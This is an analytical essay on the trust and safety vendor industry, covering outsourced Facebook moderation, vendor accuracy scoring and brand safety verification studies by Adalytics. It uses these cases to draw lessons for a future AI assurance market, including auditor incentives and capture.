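# What the trust and safety vendor industry suggests about a future AI assurance market

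## What trust and safety vendors and AI assurance firms sell

*Content Moderation Futures* (2025) defines trust and safety as the internet industry's term for the people, policies and products that support user safety. Much of this work goes to outside vendors. They moderate content, verify that advertisements run in suitable places, check identities and detect fraud for platforms, advertisers and merchants.

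AI assurance is a newer trade. Assurance firms check claims about an AI system, or about the company that developed it, and report the results to people who will rely on them. The British computing institute BCS, in *AI assurance*, compares this work to a financial auditor's check of a company's accounts. The British Standards Institution sells a service that examines a system's algorithms, models and datasets to verify that the system performs as intended, according to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). Part of the evidence for assurance comes from AI evaluations, which test what a system can do or how it behaves. The people who read the results include investors, insurers and procurement teams, as the trade association techUK reports in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*.

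These readers have little evidence for judging an assurance firm. The UK government wrote in 2025 that the quality of the services on sale was "currently unclear". Trust and safety vendors, by contrast, have sold comparable judgements for about twenty years, long enough for customers and critics to learn some of the ways the business goes wrong.

### From staffing contracts to whole systems

The first trust and safety vendors sold labour. Shulruff, Wright and Lazarus (2025), in *Online Safety Depends on a Growing Trust and Safety Vendor Ecosystem*, tell the sector's history from interviews and their own experience (Lazarus works at Meta). During the 2000s, the largest platforms had more posts, in more languages, than their own staff could review, so they outsourced the reviewing to business process outsourcing firms (BPOs), many of which also run call centres. Platforms could outsource a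 task once they had reduced it to rules and a routine. They outsourced the review of spam and pornography early, copyright violations and child sexual abuse material by the mid-2000s, and terrorism and extremism by the mid-2010s.

In the mid-2010s, start-ups also began selling classifiers, which are programs that sort content into categories such as "hate speech" and "not hate speech". Former employees of the largest platforms founded many of these start-ups and offered smaller companies the kind of classifiers those platforms had already built for themselves. The start-ups struggled to make money because each customer wanted a classifier tuned to its own rules, and few could pay for one. A platform or a later vendor acquired most of those that survived.

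From about 2018, and especially after 2021, a new group of vendors began to sell the whole workflow: tools for writing rules, the screen where moderators review posts, dashboards for managers, and reports for regulators. Large language models helped because customers can give them new rules in plain words without paying to retrain them. A platform that runs its appeals and regulatory reports on a vendor's software cannot easily leave, and Shulruff and colleagues worry that a handful of companies could shape practice across the industry.

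AI laws may not by themselves create demand for deep technical testing, judging by trust and safety vendors' experience with the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), the bloc's main law on online platforms. The DSA was supposed to bring these vendors customers, and Tremau, a French firm with two leaders who had worked on the law's development, sold advice on complying with it (Bernard, 2023, *The Evolving Trust and Safety Vendor Ecosystem*). By mid-2025, however, founders of software vendors were telling Wright that the law had produced fewer new customers than many had expected. Most small and mid-sized platforms wanted to file the right paperwork on time, and they went to consultants and accounting firms for that.

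Customers can also stop buying. After Elon Musk acquired Twitter in October 2022, the company cut half of its workforce, including nearly a third of its trust and safety team, and in January 2025 Meta announced an end to third-party fact-checking. During the wider layoffs of 2022 and 2023, budgets shrank and some sales slowed, but vendors could hire experienced staff who had lost their jobs, and platforms with fewer engineers had more reason to rent tools than to build them.

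Trust and safety vendors now also do AI work. In 2023 a manager at the BPO TaskUs told Bernard that moderation revenue had been flat for a few years while labelling data for machine-learning models had become a larger part of the business. The UK government's *UK Safety Tech Sector* (2026) reports that some firms are moving into scoring language models for safety. PwC's *Trust and Safety Outlook 2026* (2026) forecasts less routine moderation by large human teams and more adversarial testing, in which specialists attack an AI system the way a bad actor would. PwC sells consulting on the subject, so it has a commercial interest in this forecast. Still, some of today's trust and safety vendors may become AI assurance firms.

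### How large the sector is

The best-documented figures on the industry's size cover only the UK, where a government study counts 145 dedicated "safety tech" firms, with about 3,900 staff and revenue of £704 million in 2024, up 13 per cent from a year earlier. The figures come from company accounts where possible and are otherwise estimates, because many of the firms are too small to publish full accounts. The study's category includes parental controls and school web filters but leaves out Microsoft and Amazon, which also sell moderation tools.

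Safety tech firms employ 15,700 people worldwide, according to the same study. But one attendee at the industry's 2023 conference guessed that BPOs employed about 100,000 first-level moderators. Unless that guess is far too high, the study's count must omit most moderators.

It also matters who pays to have the industry counted. Bernard (2024) points out in *Trust & Safety for Investors* that the British government has promoted the industry it measures, and that a venture capital firm already invested in the field commissioned the American and international versions of the study. A philanthropic fund paid for a separate count by the consultancy Duco, which found 222 companies. Only about 62 appeared to be software firms with trust and safety as their main product.

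Market-research firms offer bigger and less reliable numbers. Their estimates of the worldwide market for "content moderation solutions" in 2025 range from $7.8 billion, in LP Information's *Global Content Moderation Solutions Market Growth Status and Outlook 2024-2030*, to $13.4 billion, about 70 per cent more, in GII Research's *Content Moderation Solutions Global Market Report*. 360iResearch's *Content Moderation Solutions Market* gives $9.9 billion. DIResearch's *Global Content Moderation Solutions Market Research Report* gives $11.2 billion, in a sales text that leaves China's market size and share blank. A law firm's blog post, Morgan Lewis' *Emerging Market Trend* (2023), had already put the market at $13 billion for 2022, without naming a source. The firms may define the market differently, which would explain part of the spread. The figures support the claim that companies spend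 billions of dollars a year on moderation, but not growth rates quoted to a decimal place.

### Doing, measuring and certifying

Vendors sell safety work, measurement and certification, which people often confuse. Safety work is done on a client's behalf, such as deleting posts that break a platform's rules. Measurement gives the client information, such as what share of an advertiser's ads ran beside violent videos. Certification means vouching for a firm to outsiders, for instance with a privacy badge that a website shows its visitors.

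Accountants have a precise test for which of these is assurance. The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) is the international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial accounts. Under it, a practitioner gathers evidence and gives a conclusion meant to raise the confidence of "intended users" in how a subject measures up against stated criteria. ICAEW, the English accountants' institute, explains in *The five elements* that at least one intended user must be someone other than the "responsible party", who answers for the subject. The definition does not cover consulting.

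Doing the work therefore never counts as assurance. Measuring it counts when the result goes to someone other than the firm being measured, such as when an advertiser receives figures about a platform. A platform that pays for a score of its own moderation and keeps it private is buying consulting. Certification counts as assurance because it is meant for outsiders.

The level of assurance also varies. For "reasonable assurance", the practitioner does enough work to state an opinion on the result. "Limited assurance" involves less work, and the practitioner reports only whether anything came to light that suggests a material misstatement. A buyer of an "assured" AI product should want to know which level it received.

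Seven cases from the vendors' record bear on AI assurance, and they fall under these services as follows.

| Case | Main service | What the vendor does |
|---|---|---|
| Outsourced content moderation | Doing | Applies a platform's rules to posts |
| Brand safety verification | Measuring | Reports whether advertisements ran beside content the advertiser wants to avoid |
| Detection of fake advertising traffic | Measuring | Estimates how many views and clicks came from bots |
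| Privacy seals | Certifying | Licenses a badge to websites for their visitors to see |
| Payment fraud guarantees | Doing | Approves or declines orders and covers losses from bad approvals |
| Audits under the DSA | Certifying | Gives an opinion on a large platform's compliance |
| Political pressure on brand safety standards | Measuring | Rates content, while officials object to the ratings |

The table includes moderation and payment fraud, although neither is assurance. In moderation, the client both writes the rules and grades the vendor. The fraud guarantee is unusual because the vendor pays for its own mistakes. The categories also overlap. A brand safety vendor that blocks an advertisement before it appears is providing the protection itself, and if it then reports how many advertisements ran safely, it is measuring its own performance.

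### Why good checking is hard to buy

Checking is a credence good, a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) uses car repair as an everyday example. The owner can tell that the car runs again, but not whether it needed the new part. The paper also cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Knowledge seems to protect the customer, though other differences between the groups could play a part.

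In their model, however, ordinary price competition keeps experts honest under certain conditions. One condition is that either the customer can verify which treatment the expert provided or the expert is liable for inadequate treatment. A buyer of AI assurance can ask for a record of the tests the firm ran, or for compensation if the verdict proves wrong.

A checker can miss a harmful item (a false negative) or flag a harmless one (a false positive). The two errors often harm different people, so a single accuracy score can hide who is harmed.

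Moral hazard is the risk that a checker shirks when nobody can see the work. For example, a house surveyor on a fixed fee may never climb into the loft. *Experts vs. Discounters* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2007) models a market in which diagnosis takes effort that customers cannot see, and the expert competes with discounters who cannot diagnose. A careful AI evaluator could face similar competitors. Adverse selection is the risk that the worst firms are the most eager to be certified, much as a used-car dealer with a bad reputation has the most to gain from a "trusted dealer" sticker.

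A car emissions test can illustrate the terms for power over a checker. Under the auditee-pays model, the firm being checked chooses and pays its checker, as a driver chooses and pays a garage. The relying party is whoever acts on the result, here the state, which decides whether the car can stay on the road. A driver who picks a garage because it passes every car is shopping for a lenient checker. Capture occurs when a checker's standards or findings shift to favour someone with power over it. A garage that hopes for years of repair work from the driver has a motive to be lenient.

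*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) looked for this behaviour in 28 million emissions tests from 11,423 facilities in New York State. Pass rates were higher where more facilities competed. Facilities with more competitors were also more likely to lose customers whose vehicles they failed, and competition increased leniency more among new entrants than among established facilities.

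Pass rates are only indirect evidence of fraud, since drivers in crowded markets might own cleaner cars, but the researchers found that explanation very unlikely. They also used a change in the testing rules. From 2004, newer cars took a computerised test that reads faults from the car's diagnostic system, while cars built before 1996 took a tailpipe test that mechanics could easily manipulate. Competition produced more leniency for the cars whose results were easier to manipulate. This matters for AI assurance because governments often hope that competition among checkers will raise quality. Competition can lower quality when the customer wants a pass, though there is less scope for this when the test is hard to fake.

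### Six questions for each case

The same six questions apply to every vendor in the table, and the New York garage shows how they work.

1. Who pays? The driver does, and can take the fee elsewhere.
2. Who relies on the verdict? The state does, on behalf of everyone who breathes the air. Neither chose the garage.
3. What can the vendor see? The garage has the whole car in front of it. AI assurance firms often see far less: the UK government lists poor access to information as a barrier, partly because developers fear for their commercial secrets.
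4. Who checks the vendor? The state licenses garages and can audit them. A covert audit in Salt Lake City in 2001 caught nearly 10 per cent of facilities testing one car in place of another. Elsewhere the check may be accreditation, a formal finding by a separate body that a checker is competent to do a stated kind of check.
5. Who bears the loss from an error? The public breathes the fumes of a car that should have failed, and the driver pays for repairs that a sound car did not need. A garage that nobody catches loses nothing by passing a dirty car.
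6. Who can punish an unwelcome finding? The driver can, by taking years of repair business to a competitor. In other trades this power may belong to someone who never paid the vendor at all, such as a platform that controls the vendor's access to data, or a government that dislikes its ratings.

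## Outsourced content moderation at Facebook and other platforms

Facebook is the best-documented buyer of outsourced moderation, the first case in the table. It writes the rules and grades the vendors that apply them.

In about 2009, 12 employees moderated Facebook using a single page of rules, according to Barrett (2020) in *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?*, a study from New York University's Stern business school. By 2010 the team could not keep up with users' reports. Dave Willner, a team member, told Barrett that outsourcing was "strictly a business-ops decision", meant to save money and let Facebook add or shed workers quickly. Facebook had about 1,000 moderators in 2013, 4,500 in 2016 and 15,000 in 2020, most of them employed by vendors.

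The consulting firm Accenture became the largest supplier. *The silent partner cleaning up Facebook for $500m a year*, The Irish Times' version of a 2021 New York Times investigation, traces its rise. Accenture won an accounting contract from Facebook in 2010 and a moderation contract by 2012. It supplied about 300 workers in 2015 and about 3,000 in 2016. By 2021 it employed more than a third of Facebook's 15,000 moderators, and its Facebook contracts were worth at least $500 million a year, though that sum includes services other than moderation.

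Facebook hired at least nine other firms. In 2017, Cognizant, an American IT services company, signed a two-year, $200 million contract, according to the Washington Examiner's *Report reveals desperate working conditions of Facebook moderators*. TaskUs earned about $150 million a year from Facebook, a third of its business. These totals do not show whether a vendor earned more for accurate decisions or only for supplying more labour, which would strongly affect its incentives.

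### Why Cognizant and Sama left

Cognizant announced in October 2019 that it would leave content moderation, giving up at least $240 million in revenue and cutting 6,000 jobs. It said the work was "not in line with our strategic vision", according to The Verge's *Facebook content moderation vendor quits the business after Verge investigations* (2019). The Verge had spent much of that year publishing accounts of conditions at Cognizant's sites, so bad publicity probably contributed to the decision. Facebook responded by expanding another vendor's site in Texas.

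Sama, a smaller contractor in Kenya, also stopped moderating for Facebook after press exposure. According to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025), Sama's moderators had told Time magazine about low pay, trauma, intimidation and union-busting. Sama then laid them off, and they took legal action against Meta, Facebook's parent company. The timing suggests a link between the exposure and Sama's exit, but does not establish why Sama left.

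Accenture considered leaving too. Its chief executive questioned the ethics of the work in 2017, and his successor, Julie Sweet, ordered a review in 2019. Executives on the Facebook account argued that the client was too lucrative to lose. Accenture kept the contracts, but began requiring senior management to approve new moderation work and listed moderation as a business risk in its annual report.

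### How Facebook scores its vendors

*The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America* (Newton, 2019) draws on interviews with a dozen current and former employees to describe the scoring system at Cognizant's site in Phoenix, Arizona.

Facebook writes the rules. At the time of Newton's article, it officially changed them every other week and sent out extra guidance almost daily. A moderator opens the next post in a queue, decides whether it breaks a rule and selects the reason, all in under 30 seconds and up to 400 times a day.

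Facebook randomly picks 50 or 60 of the roughly 1,500 decisions a moderator makes each week. A quality assurance worker, who also works for Cognizant and earns a dollar an hour more than the moderator, reviews those posts again. Facebook employees then check some of the quality assurance worker's decisions. These reviews produce the moderator's accuracy score. A moderator who rightly removes a post but selects the wrong reason loses a point.

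Moderators can appeal the errors marked against them. Clifford Jeudy, who worked at Cognizant's site in Tampa, Florida, told Barrett that he had about two-thirds of his "errors" overturned. A moderator's score therefore depends partly on how hard they argue their appeals.

A moderator in Phoenix whose score fell below 95 per cent risked dismissal, usually after some coaching. The site as a whole scored around 92 per cent. By 2020 Facebook generally set its sites a target of 98 per cent, and two moderators in Dublin told Barrett they lost their jobs when their scores fell to the mid-90s. Tampa also averaged about 92 per cent against a 98 per cent target, according to Business Insider India.

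### What luck does to a weekly score

A sample of 50 decisions is too small to judge a moderator's accuracy over a week. Suppose Facebook would agree with 95 per cent of a moderator's decisions. The moderator can score 98 per cent or more only by making at most one error in the sample.

- The chance of no errors is 0.95^50, or 7.7 per cent.
- The chance of exactly one error is 50 × 0.05 × 0.95^49, or 20.2 per cent.

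The moderator therefore has about a 28 per cent chance of meeting the target. A better moderator, right 98 per cent of the time, still has a 26 per cent chance of missing it. The table gives the same calculation for other moderators and for a longer period. The calculation assumes that errors are independent.

| How often the moderator is right | Chance of scoring 98% or more on 50 decisions (one week) | Chance of scoring 98% or more on 200 decisions (four weeks) |
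|---|---|---|
| 92% | 8% | Under 0.1% |
| 95% | 28% | 3% |
| 98% | 74% | 63% |
| 99% | 91% | 95% |

Four weeks of results distinguish fairly well between a moderator who is right 95 per cent of the time and one who is right 99 per cent of the time. A moderator who is right exactly 98 per cent of the time, which is the threshold, will often score below it however long the manager waits.

Chance hardly affects the average for a whole site. Phoenix had about 1,000 moderators, so sampling 50 decisions from each would give Facebook 50,000 a week. From these, Facebook could estimate how often the vendor agreed with it, to within about a quarter of a percentage point.

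### Agreement with the client

The score measures only whether the moderator and the auditor agree. A Phoenix moderator, whom Newton calls by the pseudonym Miguel, called the number "fake" and pointed out that Cognizant would get the point if he and the auditor both allowed an obvious sale of heroin.

A high score also cannot show that a rule prevents harm. Phoenix moderators left up a post saying that autistic people should be sterilised, because they understood that Facebook's hate speech rule did not cover autism. A moderator who deleted it would have lost a point. Barrett's summary of the rule a year later lists disability as a protected characteristic. Facebook may have changed the rule, or staff at the Phoenix site may have misread it. If the auditors shared the misreading, the score would not have revealed it.

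Posts that never reach a moderator do not affect the score. United Nations investigators said in 2018 that Facebook had played a "determining role" in the ethnic cleansing of Myanmar's Rohingya minority. During the violence, the company had at most a few moderators who spoke Burmese. They could have scored 100 per cent while nobody read most of the hateful posts. Facebook says it has since arranged the hiring of more than 100 Burmese-speaking moderators.

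Another Facebook measure, called prevalence, comes closer to measuring harm. The company samples the content people view and estimates how much of it breaks the rules, including posts that nobody reported. For early 2020, its upper estimates ranged from 5 to 8 views per 10,000 for six kinds of content, including terrorist propaganda and graphic violence. But Facebook draws the sample itself and judges it by its own rules, so prevalence cannot be used to identify a bad rule either. An AI company that graded its evaluators against its own answers would have the same problem.

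### The estimate of 300,000 errors a day

Barrett estimates that Facebook's moderators made 300,000 mistakes a day. Barrett applied a 10 per cent error rate to the more than 3 million items that users and automated systems flagged daily. The rate comes from Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, who wrote in 2018 that moderators made the wrong call in more than one case out of ten.

The sum is correct only if moderators reviewed every flagged item, which Barrett acknowledges is an assumption. The error rate is plausible, since a score of 92 per cent in Phoenix means that reviewers disagreed with 8 per cent of decisions. But the total combines false positives and false negatives, giving a deleted joke the same weight as a death threat left online, so it indicates scale but is a poor measure of harm.

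Outsiders have occasionally checked individual moderation decisions. In 2017 the news organisation ProPublica asked Facebook to explain 49 of them, mostly cases in which moderators had left up what readers considered hate speech. Facebook then admitted mistakes in 22 cases (45 per cent) that it had not previously acknowledged. That rate does not apply to moderation in general, because readers had sent in decisions they thought were wrong.

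### Working conditions and the quality of decisions

Reporting on moderators has mostly treated their pay and health as a labour issue. They also affect the quality of moderation.

Valera Zaicev reviewed Russian-language posts in Dublin for a vendor called CPL, first in Facebook's building and then in CPL's. In his first year, at Facebook's building, he handled 60 to 80 posts a day and could ask Facebook's regional specialists for help. CPL then moved him and raised his target to 350 a day. He told Barrett that his new supervisors did not know the region's slurs or its terrorist organisations. He said that quality fell, and that moderators in a hurry tend to leave up posts that perhaps should come down. This is one man's account, but it compares similar work with and without the client's experts nearby.

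Low pay and distressing material also make it hard to keep experienced people. A Phoenix moderator earned $28,800 a year, while the median Facebook employee earned $240,000. In Hyderabad, India, some moderators started at about $3,300 a year. Most of the former moderators Newton interviewed had quit after about a year. Some described colleagues who smoked marijuana during breaks or came to believe the conspiracy videos they were supposed to judge. One quality assurance worker promoted the idea that the Earth is flat.

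Several moderators have developed post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), according to their doctors. A group of American moderators sued Facebook in 2018. The company argued that it was not liable because vendors employed them, but the judge ruled against it. In May 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million without admitting wrongdoing. More than 10,000 current and former moderators were eligible for $1,000 each for medical screening, and up to $50,000 with evidence of serious harm. Doctors have since diagnosed PTSD in former Sama workers, and *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the dispute in Kenya continues.

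Barrett criticizes vendors for providing worse care to moderators, but he does not blame outsourcing for the trauma itself, since Facebook's own employees would see the same images. Accenture, for example, asked moderators to sign a form acknowledging that the job could lead to PTSD. In the same form, Accenture explained that its "wellness coaches" could not diagnose or treat mental illness.

Secrecy made all of these problems harder to discover. Cognizant's moderators signed nondisclosure agreements, which were 14 pages long in Tampa. The agreements had the legitimate purposes of protecting users' personal data and protecting moderators from users angry about a deleted post. But they also discouraged moderators from telling outsiders about a bad rule or a misleading score.

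The companies dispute much of this account. A Facebook spokeswoman told Newton that the stories did not reflect most contractors' daily experience. Five Phoenix workers, interviewed with their boss beside them, said they felt safe and supported, and one said most posts were mild. Cognizant told Barrett that counsellors were on site in Tampa 12 hours a day, seven days a week. Facebook said it had begun to require on-site counselling during all working hours and would raise American moderators' minimum pay to between $18 and $22 an hour, depending on the city.

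Newton and Barrett relied on small numbers of workers, partly because Facebook refused Barrett's requests to visit a site. Neither compared the error rates of traumatised and healthy moderators. The evidence that poor conditions lower accuracy is credible, but it does not show by how much.

### The case for outsourcing

Facebook mainly defends outsourcing by citing the coverage that vendors provide. Arun Chandra, the executive in charge of outsourced moderation, told Barrett that vendors could hire people fluent in dozens of languages and keep moderators working at all hours. They could also move staff quickly, and assigned people to Hong Kong and Iran when political turmoil there led to more reports of hate speech. Chandra added that large companies routinely outsource work outside their core expertise, such as back-office accounting.

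Barrett replies that Facebook could have hired its own moderators around the world. With a profit of $18.5 billion in 2019, it could have afforded many of them. The argument about languages supports hiring abroad, but Facebook could have done that without vendors. The stronger argument for vendors is speed, because recruiting and training thousands of employees in new countries takes time. Even with vendors, moderators understood just over 50 languages in 2020, while the platform supported more than 100.

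### Layoffs and replacement by AI

Meta now says that AI can do much of this work. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would rely less on outside vendors over the next few years as it deployed more advanced AI systems. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the firms that have supplied Meta's human reviewers.

Meta reported that in early tests the systems caught twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60 per cent fewer mistakes. They work in languages spoken by 98 per cent of people online, whereas Meta had previously covered about 80 languages. This removes much of the original reason for hiring vendors. Meta says that people will still make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to grant an appeal against the loss of an account.

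These results have the same weakness as the old accuracy scores. Meta wrote the rules, ran the test and decided what counted as a mistake, and its announcement does not give the number of posts tested. Facebook's earlier experience also suggests some caution. When it sent moderators home in March 2020 and relied more on automation, its systems flagged posts by volunteers who were making masks for doctors and nurses. Today's language models are far more capable than those systems, so the episode is more useful for deciding what to test than for predicting how the new models will perform.

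By June 2026 AI was handling half of Meta's review tasks, and the company aimed for 90 per cent by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report that Hutchinson (2026) summarises in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*. The 90 per cent figure refers to tasks, although the headline says staff. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) adds that the figure applies only to certain content formats.

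Vendors had begun cutting jobs before Meta's announcement. The Canadian firm Telus International, which had moderated content for Meta in Barcelona since 2018, laid off 2,062 workers there in 2025 after Meta ended the contract, as The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reports. In Dublin, Meta's contractor Covalen put more than 400 jobs at risk in November 2025 and eventually cut about 300, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ.

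In April 2026 Covalen put another 720 jobs at risk, and managers told staff the reason was "business conditions". Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working life, links the cuts to Meta's plan to use fewer vendors for moderation. But more than 500 of the jobs were in AI annotation (labelling data for AI systems), according to the Irish news site The Journal. Moving from moderation into AI work, as several vendors are doing, evidently does not protect a firm from losing its main client.

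*TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports that the platforms are moving some moderation work from Ireland and Spain to other countries, so AI does not account for every lost job.

### Reporting bad news to a very large client

A vendor's moderators are often the first to see that a rule is failing, but the vendor has reasons not to tell the platform. Every moderator Newton asked said that Cognizant's managers discouraged them from raising questions with Facebook, apparently for fear of annoying the client. Staff then filled gaps in the rules on their own. When Facebook's standards did not clearly cover images of erotic choking, a team leader decided to allow them unless the fingers pressed into the skin.

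Accenture's moderators risked a reprimand if they contacted Facebook directly about a problem post, according to Joshua Sklar, who had worked in Austin, Texas. He said this made Facebook slower to learn of problems and respond to them. Facebook said anyone reviewing content could escalate concerns. Both statements may be true, since a formal right to raise concerns does little for workers whose managers discourage them from using it.

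Managers at a vendor that depends on one buyer have a motive to keep that buyer happy. TaskUs risked losing a third of its business if it angered Facebook. Accenture had less to lose directly, because its Facebook contracts were a small fraction of its revenue. But Facebook also gave it a foothold in Silicon Valley, and Accenture used the work to win moderation contracts from YouTube, Twitter and Pinterest, executives told The New York Times. When a market has only a few large buyers, a vendor's reputation with one of them affects its chances with the rest.

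The client also decides whether outsiders learn about unfavorable findings. In 2019 Facebook began commissioning independent audits of how its vendors treated moderators. The audits could have tested many of the complaints against the vendors, but Chandra declined to discuss the initial findings with Barrett.

As of mid-September 2026, a court in Barcelona was still considering whether Meta and Telus punished workers for complaining. More than half of the 2,062 people whom Telus laid off had begun legal action over alleged pay discrimination, according to a lawsuit by the union FIST, and some had also sued over the psychological toll of the work. FIST calls the layoffs retaliation and wants the workers reinstated. Lawyers for Meta and Telus say the reasons were economic, and Meta describes its relationship with the vendor as "purely commercial". Even if the court finds no retaliation, other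 vendors now know that a single decision by Meta can close a site with 2,000 jobs.

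## Brand safety verification on websites and social media

DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science (IAS) are the leading vendors that check where online advertisements run. Neither depends on a single client the way Meta's moderation contractors depended on Meta. According to the *DV 2025 Annual Report*, DoubleVerify's 100 largest customers brought in an average of $4.5 million each in 2025, which is about 0.6 per cent of its revenue. Advertisers also hire the two firms to check other companies' pages, so the advertisers have no obvious reason to want a lenient verdict. In principle, this is healthier than having the audited company pay its auditor. Even so, advertisements from customers of both vendors ran on pages that marketers found appalling, and DoubleVerify, at least, kept nearly all of its business.

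### From web page to safety report

An advertiser that buys space across the web leaves the choice of individual pages to software. When someone opens a page, software auctions the empty ad slot in a fraction of a second, and the advertiser's buying software decides whether to bid. A soup company's ad can therefore appear on a page that nobody at the company has seen. Brand safety vendors offer to keep ads off unsuitable pages in four steps, and a customer can buy some steps without the others.

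1. Classification: the vendor's software reads a page and sorts it into categories such as adult content, hate speech and violence.
2. Avoidance before purchase: the buying software looks up the classification and does not bid on pages that break the advertiser's rules.
3. Blocking after purchase: the advertisement carries a piece of the vendor's code, called a tag, which can stop it from appearing on a bad page.
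4. Measurement: a tag records where the advertisement ran, and the vendor reports what share ran on acceptable pages.

The reports distinguish brand safety from brand suitability. Almost no company wants to advertise beside unsafe content, such as hate speech. Suitability depends on the customer. An airline, for example, may want to avoid news of plane crashes that a bookshop would accept.

Verification costs little per advertisement. DoubleVerify (2026) reported that it measured 9.5 trillion advertisements in 2025 and charged an average of seven cents per thousand.

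### Reasons to be lenient

Advertisers pay the seven cents whether the page is good or bad, so DoubleVerify earns nothing extra by finding a problem. It may even lose a little money. Its accounts explain that for checks before purchase it counts the advertisements "measured and purchased", so a page its filter rejects presumably brings in no fee. The advertiser will usually spend the money on another page, which limits the loss. But a very strict filter leaves fewer pages to bid on, and if that raises their price, the same budget buys fewer advertisements and DoubleVerify collects fewer fees.

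The cost of reading pages matters more. A page that shows 1,000 advertisements a year earns DoubleVerify about seven cents, and DoubleVerify would have to reread it after every edit. It therefore classifies a page only after the page has carried a certain amount of advertising. This is sensible given such small fees, but it leaves the least-visited pages unclassified.

The vendors also sell to the companies whose pages they rate. DoubleVerify's accounts divide its revenue as follows, in millions of dollars.

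| Year | Checks before purchase | Measurement | Publishers and platforms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 328.9 | 198.0 | 45.6 | 572.5 |
| 2024 | 373.1 | 226.9 | 56.8 | 656.8 |
| 2025 | 427.3 | 249.7 | 71.3 | 748.3 |

Publishers and platforms supplied 8 per cent of the total in 2023 and 9.5 per cent in 2025. IAS took in $15.7 million from publishers in the first quarter of 2024. Publishers want a "safe" rating because advertisers otherwise avoid their pages.

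There is no direct evidence that either vendor softened a rating to please a publisher, and advertisers still provide about nine-tenths of DoubleVerify's revenue. But complaints come mostly from publishers, who notice when a harsh rating costs them money, because advertisers rarely learn that a rating was too lenient. A vendor that responded only to complaints would gradually become more lenient, even if no one intended it.

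### The Adalytics study of August 2024

The most detailed outside test of these products comes from Adalytics, a start-up that studies where ads run and reviews placements for brands. It stands to gain when brands stop trusting the established vendors, so its reports deserve as much suspicion as the vendors' replies.

Adalytics' *“AI” brand safety technology* began with a request from a multinational brand whose agency, buying platform and verification vendor had all told it that its campaigns were 100 per cent safe. Adalytics found the brand's advertisements on pages with obscene titles, although the brand was paying to avoid unsafe pages before purchase, check placements afterwards and block a list of keywords.

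For the wider study, marketers from several large brands reviewed a set of pages and said which they would consider unsafe. Most of the pages that Adalytics lists are on Fandom, which hosts fan-written wikis about films and games. Adalytics then recorded which advertisements appeared on the pages, partly from URLScan.io, a public archive of pages that a bot has visited, and searched each advertisement's code for the vendors' tags. Some advertisements also contained a billing label such as "charge-maxDoubleVerifyBrandSafety", which suggests that the advertiser was paying for protection on that placement.

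Ads for IKEA, UPS and Disney ran on a page whose title called for the lynching of Black people, and the ads' code contained DoubleVerify's billing label. Adalytics could not see how DoubleVerify had rated the page. IAS, by contrast, sends its ratings for seven kinds of risk to the reader's browser, where anyone can look them up.

| Page | IAS's rating |
|---|---|
| Wiki page with a racial slur as its title | "Very low" on all seven risks |
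| Wiki page titled "Child pornography" | "Very low" on all seven risks |
| Wiki page with another sexually explicit title | "High" for adult content |
| Article about pumpkin spice lattes | "Medium" for alcohol |
| CNN article about a space capsule | "High" for adult content |
| Front page of The Washington Post | "Medium" for violence on at least one day in 10 months out of 12 |

Some of these ratings are defensible, since a newspaper's front page often does carry news of a war. The ratings involving the slur and the lattes are harder to defend. The first mistake embarrasses an advertiser, and the second takes income from a publisher that did nothing wrong.

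The study cannot show how often the vendors fail, because Adalytics used pages that marketers had already picked out as bad. It calls its data a convenience sample and acknowledges that such placements may be a small percentage of any vendor's work. It also could not see the advertisers' settings, so some of the tags may have been counting views or detecting bots rather than checking the pages' content. But hundreds of major brands and several of the largest agency groups had advertisements on these pages, and it is unlikely that all of them had chosen the wrong settings.

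DoubleVerify called the results "manipulated", according to Digiday's *New Adalytics report raises new questions about use of AI systems*. The company said the researcher had simply searched for racist terms and had left out how customers set up their campaigns. It also said it had correctly classified all the content shared with it, and that no customer had expressed concerns about the accuracy of its categories. Fandom said the examples came from old wikis with hardly any readers, and that less than 0.08 per cent of its content had been flagged as inappropriate, mostly by mistake. Fandom has 50 million pages, so that could still mean up to 40,000 flagged pages.

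DoubleVerify is right that searching for slurs is a poor way to estimate how common they are, but it is a good way to test whether a filter catches them. AdExchanger's *Adalytics Report Challenges Verifiers And Pubs That Claim 100% Brand-Safe Media* describes a reporter repeating part of the test by opening pages in a private browser window and seeing ads for Lunchables and organic milk. Half a dozen agency buyers and marketers also told AdExchanger that they had serious reservations about the vendors' accuracy, which casts doubt on the claim that nobody had complained.

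Most customers could not check the results themselves. Several media buyers told Adalytics that their reports covered whole websites, not individual pages. A brand could learn that a few of its advertisements on Fandom were unsafe, but not which ones, so it could not review the pages and dispute the result. In 2020, IAS put a demonstration of a new classifier online, which allowed outsiders to test it. A non-profit organisation did so and published its findings, and IAS allegedly removed the demonstration the next day.

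### Advertisements on an image-hosting site

In late 2024, Adalytics came across a worse problem by accident while using the URLScan.io archive to study advertisements served to bots. It noticed thousands of records from an image-hosting site, imgbb.com, and its sister address ibb.co. Anyone can upload a picture there without an account, hide it from search engines and set it to be deleted automatically. One archived page showed advertisements beside what appeared to be explicit imagery of a young child. Adalytics reported the page to the FBI and to child-protection bodies. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection believed that some of the images Adalytics reported were child sexual abuse material under Canadian law.

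The site's record was public, so a vendor could have found it without classifying any images. Adalytics' *Are ad tech vendors facilitating or monitoring ads on a website* (2025) cites annual figures from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material. The centre alerted the site to two items of such material in 2021, five in 2022 and twenty in 2023.

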